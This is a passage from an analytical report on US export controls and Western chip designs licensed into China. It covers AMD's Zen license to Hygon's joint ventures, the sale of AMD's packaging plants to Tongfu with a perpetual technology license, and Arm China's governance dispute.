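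The license requirement covered every item subject to the EAR, with no exceptions, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The only relief was that goods already on their way to China on June 24 could still be delivered.

### Did Sugon own most of THATIC?

THATIC later became Hygon Information Technology (海光信息), and "Hygon" from here on means that parent company. Before Hygon floated on the Shanghai stock exchange, the exchange questioned it closely about its owners. In its reply to the second round of questions, *第二轮审核问询函回复* (2022), Hygon reported that Sugon held 32.10 percent of its shares and that no shareholder had controlled it between 2019 and 2021. Sugon's stake was probably larger at the time of the 2019 Entity List decision, because new investors bought in during July 2020, but it was only about 36 percent if Sugon held the same number of shares throughout.

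BIS may have counted shares held by people with ties to Sugon as part of Sugon's stake. Former Sugon executives controlled an investment partnership that held another 12.41 percent of Hygon, and Sugon's president was one of the partnership's core investors. An employee fund held 6.99 percent, and everyone on its management committee had once worked for Sugon. Together with Sugon's own shares, these holdings came to 51.5 percent. Hygon told the exchange that these people had left Sugon voluntarily and that there was no agreement to vote together.

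The answer made little difference to the listing. Officials can list a company because of the risk it poses, and Hygon's ties to a 36 percent shareholder that was also its main customer would probably have been enough to justify listing it. In 2019, related companies bought 87 percent of what Hygon sold.

### What AMD had to stop, and what Hygon kept

Three weeks earlier, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had called the deal a "single-generation technology license" and said AMD was not discussing further transfers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019), published on June 4. The ventures would therefore get the original Zen core but not its successor, Zen 2. Su did not say whether the trade war was a reason. Sugon had been planning an exascale supercomputer based on Zen 2, so at least one of the partners had hoped to get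 the newer core.

If Su was right, the listing did not cancel any planned transfer of designs. It did end AMD's support for the designs already transferred. Hygon told the exchange that AMD stopped its technical services after the listing and that Hygon developed its later products alone. Su had said that AMD was doing little of the work by then, so losing its support may have had only a modest effect.

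The IP license survived because the Entity List restricts exports and does not cancel private contracts. Hygon said in March 2022 that it was complying with the license agreement and that nothing had yet stopped it from using AMD's technology. It repeated this in the announcement of its stock market listing that August (海光信息, 2022). Hygon also has to license back to AMD any IP it derives from AMD's technology, but it thought AMD was unlikely to use that IP because AMD had moved on to newer cores.

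The listing also affected Hygon's other suppliers. By early 2022 some makers of chip-design software had not renewed their contracts, and Hygon warned investors that it would lose access to those programs when the existing terms ended. It had also bought ready-made circuits from foreign firms to connect its processors to memory and other devices. Hygon could keep using each circuit for as long as it sold the product the circuit was meant for, but a new generation of processor normally needed new circuits. Hygon said it had found replacements by buying from Chinese suppliers, commissioning some and designing others itself.

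The listing affected Hygon's future products more than its current ones. Hygon could keep selling its existing processors using the designs, circuits and software it already had, as long as some company would manufacture them.

### Who makes the chips

GlobalFoundries, the US-based foundry that made the first Dhyana processors, could no longer ship chips from the United States to HMC without an export license. Foundries outside the United States initially faced fewer restrictions, because the general foreign direct product rule did not cover ordinary silicon processors in 2019 and BIS did not add its broader rules for supercomputers and advanced chips until 2022.

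Hygon owns no factory. It finishes the layout of a chip and pays other companies to make, package and test it. Its annual report for 2025, 海光信息's *2025年年度报告* (2026), identifies its five largest suppliers only by number, so the list does not reveal which foundry replaced GlobalFoundries. Hygon would have good reason not to name a foundry, since doing so could expose the foundry to pressure from Washington. The largest supplier accounted for 17 percent of purchases. Hygon also reported that it had built an entirely Chinese supply chain for packaging.

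The lack of a named foundry matters because Stewart Randall argued in 2019 that the design would be of little use without GlobalFoundries' process. But Hygon's revenue more than doubled in 2020 and again in 2021. Stock from 2019 may have supplied some of the early sales, but it could hardly have supported that growth for long. Hygon probably either found a foundry with a compatible process or redid the physical layout for a different one.

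### Five generations of processor

Hygon numbers its processor generations from one to five. The dates below come from its 2022 reply to the exchange and from notes by two brokerage analysts, 李 (2024) and 方 (2025), in *海光信息（688041）*.

| Generation | Dates | AMD's support |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon 1 | Design began in 2016, on sale from 2018 | Throughout development |
| Hygon 2 | First samples in June 2019, on sale from April 2020 | Available until the samples |
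| Hygon 3 | Main product in 2023 | Ended before the launch |
| Hygon 4 | On sale by December 2025 | None reported |
| Hygon 5 | In development in 2024, the newest generation by December 2025 | None reported |

Customers first bought Hygon 2 in 2020, after the listing, but Hygon must have finished the version it sent out as samples before AMD's help stopped, because a foundry has to make a chip before a company can send out samples. Hygon 1 and Hygon 2 were still Hygon's only processors on sale at the end of 2021.

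Hygon tested one of its processors from this period, the 7285, against six Intel server chips released in 2020 and called their measured performance broadly equal. Its underwriter, which reviewed the comparison for the exchange, agreed that the gap was small. The choice of rivals helped Hygon get this result, because it had picked Intel chips with similar core counts and speeds, and the comparison did not include AMD's newer server processors, which had up to 64 cores.

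Hygon's own descriptions are the main evidence of how much of Zen remains in the later generations. In its 2025 annual report, Hygon says it has greatly improved branch prediction (guessing which instructions a program will need next), enlarged and reorganized the caches, added instructions for AI, and designed its own microcode. Its chips support DDR5 memory and CXL, a newer standard for connecting processors to other devices. The first Zen chips supported neither, so at least the parts around the core must be new.

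AMD's account makes these changes harder to explain. After Tom's Hardware reported that the venture had received Zen's source code, AMD asked for a correction, saying it had not transferred the code but the venture could modify some parts of the design. Reworking branch prediction without source code is very difficult. If AMD's correction was accurate and complete, Hygon's engineers must have written much of the later cores themselves. Otherwise, they may have had more access to Zen through HMC than AMD acknowledged.

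The names Hygon uses are weak evidence of how much of AMD's design remains in its chips. In the same annual report, Hygon calls two blocks on its chips the Data Fabric and the Unified Memory Controller, which are AMD's names for the corresponding parts of Zen. But it also uses AMD's term 3D V-Cache for memory stacked on top of a processor, which AMD introduced only after the listing, so Hygon's engineers evidently still read what AMD publishes, as any competitor would. A laboratory test of a Hygon 4, like the one Cutress and Wilson ran on Dhyana, would be much better evidence.

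### AMD's ventures are still in business

HMC and the design company stayed in business after 2019. Hygon's annual report lists both as subsidiaries, with 2025 revenue of 4.4 billion yuan for HMC and 11.7 billion yuan for the design company. The design company's revenue equals about four fifths of the group's 14.4 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion), although some of it may come from sales within the group.

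The 2022 reply to the exchange confirms the trade press's figures for AMD's stakes, 51 percent of HMC and 30 percent of the design company. Besides the fee and the royalty, AMD was to get a share of the design company's profits. HMC was a production center meant only to break even. By the end of 2021 neither venture had paid out any profit, though AMD's share of that year's earnings was 226 million yuan. The underwriter interviewed AMD's head of strategy and investment and its head of China, who had no objection to how the ventures were being run.

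AMD probably still owned its stake in 2025. Hygon's group profit that year was 3.60 billion yuan before tax, and the net profit belonging to Hygon's own shareholders was 2.54 billion yuan. The design company earned 3.66 billion yuan, so an outside owner with 30 percent would be entitled to 1.10 billion yuan, which is close to the difference between the two group figures after allowing for tax. If that owner was AMD, its share of the year's profit was worth about $150 million, or half of the fee it announced in 2016. This is legal because the Entity List restricts what AMD can send but does not stop it from owning shares or receiving money.

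According to these accounts, Hygon sells most of its new processors through the venture. If it no longer needed anything from AMD, it could sell them through a wholly owned subsidiary and keep all of the profit. The newer cores may still contain AMD's Zen design, or Hygon may need AMD's rights to make x86 chips at all, however thoroughly it has rewritten the core. The license agreement might also require derived products to go through the ventures. On any of these explanations, Hygon's business still depended on the 2016 deal nine years later.

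### Growth, flotation and a failed merger

Hygon lost money until 2020 and made its first profit in 2021. The figures for 2026 come from 海光信息's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), its third-quarter report.

| Period (selected) | Revenue, billion yuan | Net profit, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| 2020 | 1.02 | −0.04 |
| 2021 | 2.31 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 6.01 | 1.26 |
| 2024 | 9.16 | 1.93 |
| 2025 | 14.38 | 2.54 |
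| January to September 2026 | 14.95 | 2.85 |

Hygon went public in August 2022, selling 300 million new shares at 36 yuan each. The sale raised about 10.8 billion yuan, which gave the company money to replace what it had lost. In 2025 it spent 4.6 billion yuan (about $640 million) on research and development, more than twice AMD's original license fee. At the end of that year, 2,766 of its 3,333 employees worked in research and development. Hygon says that many of the senior staff among them had worked for well-known chip companies and had already designed x86 or Arm processors.

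Revenue is a weak measure of how good Hygon's chips are because the company sells only in China, where the government has encouraged state bodies, banks and telecoms companies to buy domestic processors. Sales also depend heavily on a few customers. Five accounted for 90 percent of sales in 2025, and one of them, a related company, for 57 percent, which Hygon attributed to a special project. The annual report does not name that company, but zhangxinyue (2025), writing about the merger plan, described Sugon as Hygon's largest customer. Hygon's tie to Sugon, which led BIS to list it, was apparently as important to the business as ever.

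In May 2025 the two companies announced that Hygon would absorb Sugon, its largest shareholder. Sugon's shareholders were to receive 0.5525 Hygon shares for each of theirs, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese chip heavyweight abandons acquisition of server firm* (2025). TrendForce (2025) put the size of the merger at $16.4 billion. The merger would have joined a chip designer to a maker of complete computers. It would have had little effect on their position under US law, because both were already on the Entity List. Hygon's board called off the merger on December 9, 2025. The company said that the deal was large, involved many parties and had taken a long time to work out, and that the market had changed considerably since work on it began. Sugon still held 27.96 percent of Hygon in September 2026.

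Growth slowed during 2026, from about 67 percent in the first half of the year to 45 percent in the third quarter. Li (2026), in *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand, but growth slows*, also reported a 51 percent fall in the share price. 中财网's market summary *海光信息Q4业绩提速在即 新一代CPU DCU落地放量* (2026) attributed the slower quarter to late deliveries and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Meanwhile, Hygon was building up supplies. Its advance payments to suppliers doubled in nine months to 5.9 billion yuan, and its operations used 2.4 billion yuan more cash than they brought in.

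### Where the AI accelerators came from

Hygon's second product line is the DCU, or deep-learning computing unit, a graphics processor (GPU) adapted for general calculation. Customers use it to train and run AI models. AMD presented the 2016 deal as one about server processors, and the later arguments in Washington were about x86, but neither fact shows that Hygon developed the DCU without AMD.

An accounting passage in Hygon's 2022 reply makes that unlikely. The exchange had asked how HMC and the design company divided the income from their products. Hygon answered that they split the gross profit in proportion to the license fees each owed AMD for CPU and GPU technology, which were $71 million for HMC and $309 million for the design company. AMD had therefore licensed some GPU technology to the ventures. The fees total $380 million, $87 million more than AMD announced in 2016. The GPU license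 may account for the difference, but Hygon did not give separate prices.

Hygon also treated the DCU as a product of the ventures. When sales began in the second half of 2021, HMC sold the chips to the design company, as it did with the processors, and the two shared the profit by the same formula. *国产 CPU 领军，受益于行业信创加速，成长空间广阔* (缪 and 张, 2022), a broker's note written for the flotation, described both product lines as independently developed by Hygon from technology that AMD had licensed early on. According to 李, the DCU is compatible with ROCm, AMD's software for programming its own GPUs. Compatibility alone would prove little about the DCU's origins, since ROCm is largely open source and any chipmaker can adapt it.

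The first DCU therefore very probably began with AMD technology. It is less clear which AMD GPU it came from, how complete the design was and when AMD delivered it. 方 dates the start of design work to 2018, so AMD could have helped for at most a year and a half before the listing. If the GPU license already existed in June 2019, Su either left it out when she described a single-generation license or included it without saying so. She had been asked whether AMD would continue with the venture during the trade war, and may not have been thinking of GPUs.

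Hygon launched a second DCU in late 2023. By the end of 2025, it had a third on the market and a fourth in development. 中财网's *海光信息双芯放量叠加AI推理爆发 保供能力成核心驱动力* (2026) reported in October that the next flagship was close to mass production and that AI computing centers and large internet companies were using Hygon's DCUs at scale. Hygon says it has adapted the chips to 365 widely used AI models, but it does not report DCU revenue separately from processor revenue.

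Under the old pricing formula, HMC received 30 to 40 percent of what the design company earned on processors and about 65 percent of what it earned on DCUs, which had lower margins. In 2025 HMC's revenue was 38 percent of the design company's. If the formula had not changed, processors still made up most of the ventures' sales, and DCUs were a smaller business than Hygon's publicity suggests. This inference is rough because Hygon had said it would adjust the formula as needed, and it may sell some DCUs through other subsidiaries.

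### A lasting industry or a frozen design

Critics of the deal can argue that it gave China a processor industry that has continued without AMD. AMD's defenders can reply that the listing limited the transferred technology to a 2017 design and that Hygon's own engineers developed the rest. Hygon's products from different years support each argument.

Up to about 2022, the evidence favors the critics. Hygon 1, Hygon 2 and the first DCU were the only products Hygon had sold by the end of 2021, and work on all of them began while AMD was still allowed to help. Sales of these products gave Hygon its first profit and sustained it through its flotation. Hygon also told the exchange that its engineers had gone through the whole process of designing a high-end processor while working on Hygon 1, and had built their design team and methods around that work. The underwriter accepted this after reading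 the AMD contracts and project records. Hygon had an incentive to exaggerate its skills to investors, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how much it owed to AMD, an American company that could no longer help it.

AMD's defenders have the better argument about Hygon 3 and later processors. Hygon launched them without AMD's support, spent far more on them than it had paid for Zen, and added features that Zen did not have. In 2019, experts told the Journal that the partners would struggle to produce further generations without American technology. Hygon has since produced three, which suggests the experts were too pessimistic, though nobody outside the company has shown how these chips compare with current AMD and Intel ones. Hygon has also kept changing the design, so "frozen" is too strong a description.

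Even so, the AMD deal is partly responsible for the later products. The engineers who designed Hygon 3 had learned on Hygon 1, the company paid them with money from selling AMD-based chips, and most of its revenue still passes through companies that AMD partly owns. Hygon might have succeeded without AMD by hiring experienced designers and using another instruction set, but it would have started years later and without access to x86 software.

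A transferred design can stay useful long after the transfers stop. Zen was licensed in early 2016, and almost six years later, two and a half years after the listing, every Hygon processor on sale was still based on it. Buyers in government and banking wanted a domestic chip that ran their existing x86 programs, and they did not need the fastest one. The rights to the design were apparently still valuable in 2025.

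The timing of the rule probably mattered more than its severity. Hygon sent out the first samples of Hygon 1 in August 2017, two months after Commerce wrote to AMD about possible violations. If BIS had listed the partners then, it would have cut off AMD's help before any customer had bought a chip, Hygon 2 was ready or work on the DCU had started.

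## AMD's packaging plants and the permanent license to Tongfu

On April 29, 2016, eight days after it announced the processor license, AMD completed the sale of a controlling stake in its only two packaging plants to Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, a Chinese company now called Tongfu Microelectronics. The plants are in Suzhou, in eastern China, and Penang, Malaysia. AMD also gave them a free, permanent license to the technology they were using. As of April 2026, Tongfu was not on any US export control list, unlike Hygon, and AMD was still buying from the plants.

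### The buyers and their money

AMD's *Form 8-K* (2015), a notice to investors with the purchase agreement attached, valued the two plants at about $436 million. Tongfu paid about $371 million for 85 percent, and AMD kept the other 15 percent. AMD expected to receive about $320 million after tax and other costs, and repeated that estimate in its *Form 8-K* (2016) announcing the completed sale.

Most of the buyers' money came from the Chinese state. Tongfu described the financing in 通富微电's *关于《中国证监会行政许可项目审查一次反馈意见通知书》（[163440]号）之反馈意见回复（修订稿）* (2016), its reply to questions from the Chinese securities regulator. Tongfu and the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund for the chip industry, put 2.46 billion yuan into two holding companies. The fund supplied 1.81 billion yuan, or 74 percent. Its share of the full price was closer to 65 percent, because the buyers also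 borrowed 394 million yuan from the Suzhou plant to pay AMD for cash the plant held.

Tongfu controlled the plants with about a quarter of the capital. It owned 50.5 percent of the first holding company, which owned 52.4 percent of the second, and the second bought the plants. In October 2016 Tongfu agreed to buy out the fund with new shares, which would give the fund about 15 percent of Tongfu.

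According to AMD, the deal included about 1,700 employees and the management team. The staff in Suzhou and Penang had been packaging AMD's chips for years, so they already had the know-how, whereas THATIC's engineers had to learn from AMD how to work with its processor design. The purchase agreement also provided for bonuses, paid over three to five years, to keep selected staff from leaving.

### Why CFIUS did not review the sale

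In *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Wilcox (2026) says that CFIUS did not review the sale because it counted as a routine restructuring, with AMD giving up manufacturing to concentrate on design. Wilcox cites AMD's 2015 filing, but AMD does not mention CFIUS in its summary of the deal.

A simpler explanation is that CFIUS very probably had no jurisdiction, whatever AMD's reasons for selling. Tongfu bought shares in a Chinese company and a Malaysian company, each with its plant in its own country, and neither was a US business. Wilcox also raises the possibility that CFIUS could retrospectively review old IP licenses. That looks unpromising here for the same reason, since the 2018 reform did not remove the US-business requirement for joint ventures.

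### What packaging is, and why AI chips need more of it

Packaging protects a fragile bare chip and lets it connect to a computer. The plants used a method called flip-chip packaging. The chip arrives with tiny bumps of solder on its face, and a machine turns it over, places it on a small circuit board called a substrate, and melts the solder to join them. Resin then fills the gap to keep the joints from cracking, since the silicon and the substrate expand at different rates when heated. A heat-conducting layer and often a metal lid go on top. Balls, pins or flat contacts underneath connect the package to the computer. The plant then tests the finished product.

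Wilcox notes that in 2016 Washington thought of packaging as mature, high-volume work. AI has made it much more important, because an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and an ordinary substrate has room for too few wires between the processor and its memory. Chipmakers now use 2.5D packaging, which places the two side by side on a layer of silicon with far finer wiring, or stack chips on top of each other. They also build large processors out of several smaller chips, called chiplets. Wilcox cites a Chinese securities report from March 2026 arguing that packaging, not chip manufacture, was limiting the supply of AI chips.

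The Tongfu deal covered flip-chip packaging, which is older than the 2.5D packaging that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC does for AMD's MI300X AI accelerator. Wilcox argues that the flip-chip methods AMD licensed are a foundation for the advanced ones, which is reasonable, since a 2.5D assembly still has to be mounted on a substrate and cooled. But he also calls the license the foundation of the chiplet packaging that Tongfu told investors about in March 2026, and he offers no technical evidence for this. Tongfu already had some flip-chip technology of its own before the sale.

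The plants greatly improved Tongfu's position. Its chairman, Shi Mingda, said in the joint press release, copied in Hartware's *AMD and Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics Co., Ltd. Close On Semiconductor Assembly* (2016), that the deal would make its flip-chip packaging world-class and raise advanced packaging to 70 percent of its revenue. Liang's *Tongfu Microelectronics taps AMD synergy to command the AI packaging frontier* also calls the purchase a significant leap for the company.

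### The license, clause by clause

AMD left the IP license out of the documents it filed with the US securities regulator and gave only a short summary. Tongfu described the license in more detail because the Chinese regulator had asked whether the plants could operate independently of AMD.

| Term | AMD's filing, October 2015 | Tongfu's reply, December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Perpetual and irrevocable | The same, and the rights survive the end of the agreement |
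| Price | Not stated | Free in both directions |
| Technology | What AMD owned and used for packaging at the existing plants | What AMD owned and actually used at the two plants when the agreement took effect |
| Place | Improvements only for internal use at each plant | All use only for business at the two plants |
| Passing it on | Not stated | Not transferable, with limited rights to sublicense |
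| Customers | Not stated | No limit mentioned |
| Plants' improvements | AMD may use those made during the five-year term, but the plants need not disclose them | AMD may use those made during the term |

The two accounts are consistent, and Tongfu's also covers what happens if one partner breaches the agreement. The other partner can end it if the breach is serious and is not fixed within ten days, but the plants still keep their rights to the technology. The license to use AMD's name and logo has safeguards that the technology license lacks. It ends if AMD's stake falls below 5 percent, and AMD can cancel it if someone else takes control of a plant without AMD's approval.

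The license mainly restricts where the plants can use the technology. They may copy and improve AMD's methods, but only for their own business, so Tongfu has no general right to use them at its other factories. What people know is harder to restrict. Tongfu's reply describes regular meetings where its managers and the plants' managers discussed their packaging experience in depth. The restriction may also have become less clear as the business grew. Wilcox reports that the Penang company announced a new site at Batu Kawan in 2022, and whether the license covers work there depends on how the contract defines the Penang plant.

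The license is also limited to technology in use in 2016, which was good enough for AMD's best products at the time. Tongfu listed Zeppelin (which it spelled "Zepplin"), AMD's code name for the eight-core chip in its first Zen processors, among the chips using AMD's licensed patents. AMD must have given the plants further instructions for each later product, but the license as Tongfu describes it does not give them permanent rights to later technology.

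Tongfu listed 61 patent entries that the plants were using, with filing dates from 1992 to 2013. Most concern heat, resin, solder, substrates and testing. A few relate to stacked chips, but none of the titles mentions the silicon layers that connect AI processors to memory. Forty of the 61 are more than 20 years old, the normal life of a patent, so most of these inventions are probably now free for anyone to use. The unpublished methods and the staff's experience are probably worth more, and export controls can cover them, whereas published patents fall outside the EAR.

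### Who else can use the plants

Wilcox emphasizes that the license lets the plants serve any customer. He is probably right, though the phrase he uses as evidence, "AMD and other customers", comes from Tongfu's financial adviser, not the license. Tongfu wrote elsewhere in the reply that the plants would use AMD's technology to make products for other companies, and AMD had announced in 2015 that the venture would serve a broad range of customers.

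The plants began working for customers other than AMD within months. By December 2016 the Penang plant was packaging a product for the American chip designer Broadcom in volume, and Suzhou was starting volume production for the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. BIS had put ZTE on the Entity List that March, though it had temporarily suspended most of the restrictions. Five more companies, including Samsung and VIA, were testing samples or discussing prices. Tongfu forecast that AMD's share of the plants' revenue would fall from 99 percent in late 2016 to 68 percent in 2021.

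AMD has one safeguard that Wilcox does not discuss. As long as it owns at least 5 percent of a plant, the directors it appoints must agree before the plant forms a strategic partnership with one of AMD's direct competitors. Huawei, which designs AI chips, seems to qualify as a competitor. However, an ordinary packaging order might not count as a strategic partnership, and AMD could choose to approve such a partnership.

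### A private contract does not bind the government

Wilcox describes Tongfu as "beyond the reach of the current U.S. regulatory regime". He reasons that export controls deal with the movement of items, while AMD has already transferred this technology permanently by contract.

Because the license is irrevocable, AMD cannot withdraw its permission, but the license does not bind the US government. BIS could still forbid AMD to send the plants any more files, and the license would be no defense. Something similar happened to Hygon, which kept its IP license but lost AMD's technical help after the US added it to the Entity List in 2019.

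AMD and Tongfu planned for US export controls when they signed the purchase agreement. It included a separate memorandum covering any US approval needed to send goods, software or technology to the plants, including after the sale, or for the plants to possess and use them. AMD had 60 days to decide whether it needed an approval. If AMD decided it did, the sale could not close without one unless the parties waived that condition. Tongfu's lawyers could object, but AMD made the final decision.

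AMD did not mention its decision in its notice of the completed sale, and Tongfu's list of approvals for the purchase contains only Chinese ones. The list is weak evidence that AMD needed no export license, because it also omits a Malaysian approval that the contract required.

The license does leave AMD with no claim against the plants for using its patents or trade secrets, as long as they stay within its terms. Otherwise, AMD could have sued them, perhaps with encouragement from Washington.

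### What BIS can do about technology already in the plants

AMD's American technology stayed subject to the EAR after Tongfu bought the plants. Sending AMD's unpublished process files from Penang to Suzhou would be a reexport, and passing them from Suzhou to an unrelated Chinese factory would be an in-country transfer. BIS can require a license for either.

As with Hygon, BIS has much less power over a company that keeps using technology it already has for the same kind of work. Even the sale may have involved little new exporting, because AMD had already sent the technology to these companies while it owned them, and they remained the same legal entities under new shareholders. Wilcox is right that the rules came too late in this case.

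Work for a new customer is less clear. If Suzhou used AMD's methods to package chips for a company on the Entity List, BIS might argue that the end use had changed. The plant could answer that it was still packaging chips, as before. Some of the methods may not be American, since the plants' own engineers also developed technology. In 2016 Suzhou held seven Chinese patents of its own, for minor devices such as a cleaner for processor sockets.

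### The chips that leave the plants

BIS has more power over what the plants produce. The foreign direct product rule may cover chips packaged there, because the EAR's definition of production includes assembly and testing. A plant that packaged a chip for Huawei could need an export license to deliver it if the plant used AMD technology of a type named in the 2020 Huawei version of the rule. It might also need a license if it packaged or tested the chip with American machines.

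The companies have not published the export classification of AMD's technology, so it is unclear whether the technology would trigger the rule. This may not matter much in practice. An advanced Huawei chip would probably be subject to the EAR before it arrived for packaging, because the factory that made the silicon would have used American equipment.

BIS introduced a list of approved packaging firms in 2025. Wilcox notes that advanced chips packaged by a firm not on the list can need an export license, and that the Penang plant cannot join the list because its parent is Chinese. BIS can therefore restrict a plant's products even though it cannot remove the knowledge there, so "cannot reach" is too strong. But a rule on shipments is hard to enforce when a plant in Suzhou delivers to a customer elsewhere in China.

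### No public evidence of work for Huawei

Wilcox reports that Tongfu named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important customer in a passage of its 2016 reply that refers to the former AMD plants. But HiSilicon is not among the seven companies that Tongfu named in the same document as new customers or prospects for those plants, so Tongfu may have served it from other factories. Work for HiSilicon in 2016 would not have broken the later restrictions, because BIS did not list Huawei until 2019.

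Wilcox found no later filing that shows Tongfu using AMD's technology for customers other than AMD. He also reports that Tongfu declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Packaging companies often keep their customers' names confidential, so the refusal is not evidence that the plant packages them.

He also points to Malaysia's announcement in May 2025 that it would host a system built on Ascend chips, which it withdrew within a day under American pressure. This adds very little to his argument, because a computing center in the same country as the Penang plant could still use chips packaged elsewhere.

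### What it would cost AMD

The strongest practical obstacle to American action is AMD's reliance on the plants. According to Wilcox, AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, 25 percent more than a year earlier. Li reports in *Chinese leading packaging and testing company TF Microelectronics* that Tongfu has told investors it does about 80 percent of AMD's packaging and testing.

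The purchases average about $500 million a quarter, a small sum next to the $11.5 billion in revenue that AMD (2026) reported for the second quarter of 2026. AMD's exposure is greater than that, however, because it cannot sell a processor until someone has packaged it. If BIS put the plants on the Entity List, AMD would need export licenses to send them controlled chips, test programs and instructions for new products. PC and server processors would probably be affected most, since TSMC does the most advanced packaging for AMD's AI accelerators.

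Under the deal, AMD agreed to pay the plants to package a list of products for five years and to help them reach a combined profit of $20 million a year for the first three. From May to November 2016, the plants packaged 37 million chips for AMD, 55 percent more than in the same months of 2015.

Wilcox writes that no other supplier could take over this volume for AMD's core processors. That is plausible in the short term, since AMD would have to find capacity and test each product at a new plant. It is less convincing over several years, because a long notice period would give AMD time to move more of its work. Even in 2016, AMD could also use other plants for 16 of the 43 product versions in the supply contract.

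BIS could also stop short of a full listing and let AMD keep supplying the plants on condition that they do no work for companies on the Entity List. Tongfu would have good reason to accept, because AMD is the plants' largest customer. BIS could check compliance more easily in Penang than in Suzhou, where it would need Chinese cooperation to inspect the plant.

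## Arm, Qualcomm and VIA: other processor designs licensed through Chinese joint ventures

AMD was one of several foreign chip firms that shared processor technology with Chinese companies they part-owned. VIA Technologies, a Taiwanese firm, founded Zhaoxin with the Shanghai city government in 2013. Qualcomm, an American maker of phone chips, formed a server-chip venture with the southwestern province of Guizhou in January 2016, a month before AMD signed with THATIC. The British design firm Arm sold most of its Chinese subsidiary to local investors in 2018. Comparing these ventures with AMD's helps show which results came from the details of AMD's deal and which tend to follow whenever a firm licenses a processor this way.

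### Arm sells control of its Chinese business

Arm designs processor cores, licenses them to chipmakers and collects a royalty on each chip sold. Nearly every smartphone uses Arm's instruction set. Most customers license a finished core, but some pay for the right to design their own cores that run Arm instructions.

In June 2018 Arm, then owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, sold 51 percent of Arm Technology (China), usually called Arm China, to a group led by the Chinese investment company Hopu for about $775 million. Arm gave the venture certain exclusive rights to license its designs to Chinese customers, and almost all of Arm's Chinese revenue has since come through the venture.

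Clarke (2023) wrote in *Arm IPO filing reveals depth of Chinese risk* that Arm gave up its majority "presumably under pressure" from Beijing, but this is a guess. Woz Ahmed, a consultant quoted by The Wire China, thought the sale would have suited the Chinese government because a locally owned company was more likely to invest in the Chinese market. That gives Beijing a motive, but it doesn't show that officials pressured Arm.

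Arm China's IP license restricts its engineers more tightly than AMD restricted Hygon's. According to Arm's September 2023 share prospectus, Arm China may not develop microprocessor cores, and it needs Arm's consent to develop products derived from Arm's designs. It may design other products, even if they compete with Arm's. AMD's partners could modify parts of the Zen design, and Hygon built later generations on it. Arm China mainly acquired a sales business, with access to a great deal of Arm's technology but little right to alter it.

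### Allen Wu and the company seal

Arm China's board voted in June 2020 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Arm and Hopu, whose combined stake was about 83 percent in 2023, supported the decision. Wu refused to leave. The Wire China reported that he kept the company's seal and the resulting two-year stand-off prevented Arm China from making major business changes.

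Chinese companies stamp contracts and official forms with a registered seal, and outsiders generally treat a stamped document as the company's own act. The public business register also lists one legal representative for each company, who can sign on its behalf. Wu held the seal and was the legal representative. To remove him, the other shareholders had to change the register, and applications to do so are normally stamped with the seal. Meanwhile, Wu could issue stamped statements that he was still in charge, and banks, staff and customers had little choice but to deal with him.

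The stand-off ended in April 2022, when Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative for Arm China. Wu and companies he controlled then began a series of lawsuits over how Arm China was run. By September 2023, Arm China had won every case that a trial court had decided, though Wu could still appeal.

A larger stake would not have helped Arm, because the shareholders had the votes from the start. Arm needed a Chinese local authority to act, and that took almost two years. AMD owned 51 percent of HMC and could outvote its partner, but if the managers in Chengdu had ignored the vote, AMD would also have depended on Chinese officials or courts to enforce it.

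Arm's business in China continued through the dispute. China supplied 20 percent of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2021 and 18 percent the next year, both during the dispute, and 25 percent the year after. Some commentators at the time described the dispute as the theft of Arm's technology, but the problems Arm later described were more ordinary.

### What Arm told investors in 2023

Arm had to explain all this in its prospectus when SoftBank sold some of its Arm shares to the public in September 2023. Che's *Softbank-backed Arm warns of ‘significant’ China risk* reports that the prospectus mentioned China 350 times. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from being sued, so they cover many things that will never happen. The more useful passages describe what had already happened or how the venture worked.

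By then Arm had no direct stake in the venture. In March 2022 it had transferred its shares to a SoftBank subsidiary, which held about 48 percent of Arm China. Arm kept a non-voting 10 percent of that subsidiary, equal to 4.8 percent of Arm China. Hopu held about 35 percent of Arm China and other Chinese investors about 17 percent. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the local owners included entities affiliated with Wu, so he apparently still had an interest in the company after losing his job. SoftBank could appoint only a minority of the directors, one of whom was Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas.

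This venture was Arm's largest customer, accounting for 24 percent of its revenue. Arm calculated what the venture owed from figures that the venture supplied. Those figures had sometimes been late or wrong, and some payments had also been late. Arm believed it had resolved the causes, and its contract allowed it to audit the venture.

The most important disclosure for export controls was that Arm China held or could access important Arm IP, including designs, and customer data on its own computer systems. Arm China was contractually required to protect this material, but Arm admitted that it had only a limited ability to check how Arm China did so. The same issue arose with HMC, where AMD's protections depended on who could read which files.

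### How the controls reached a British company

Arm told investors that the fastest processor in Neoverse, its line of server cores, met or exceeded the performance limits in both American and British export controls. Arm therefore needed an export license from each government to deliver the design to a Chinese customer. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Company Arm Discloses China-Related Export Licensing Challenges* (2023) reported that Arm did not expect to receive a license for certain high-performance cores.

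British controls apply because Arm exports from Britain, which takes its list of restricted technology from the same Wassenaar agreement as the United States. American controls apply to American technology whatever the exporting company's nationality. Arm has a large design center in Austin, Texas, and designs produced there stay under the EAR even if Arm sends them to Cambridge and then to Shanghai. A core designed in both countries can also be covered if controlled American technology makes up enough of its value.

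Arm did not say which control-list entry covered its core. It was most likely 3E002, the entry for processor-core technology that also mattered to AMD. One of the entry's current tests covers cores that can produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per cycle. Arm's Neoverse V1 has two 256-bit vector units and can produce eight. The Neoverse N2 has two 128-bit units and can produce four, which meets the limit but does not exceed it. The entry exempts multimedia extensions, but Arm designed its newer vector instructions for scientific computing, so they may not qualify.

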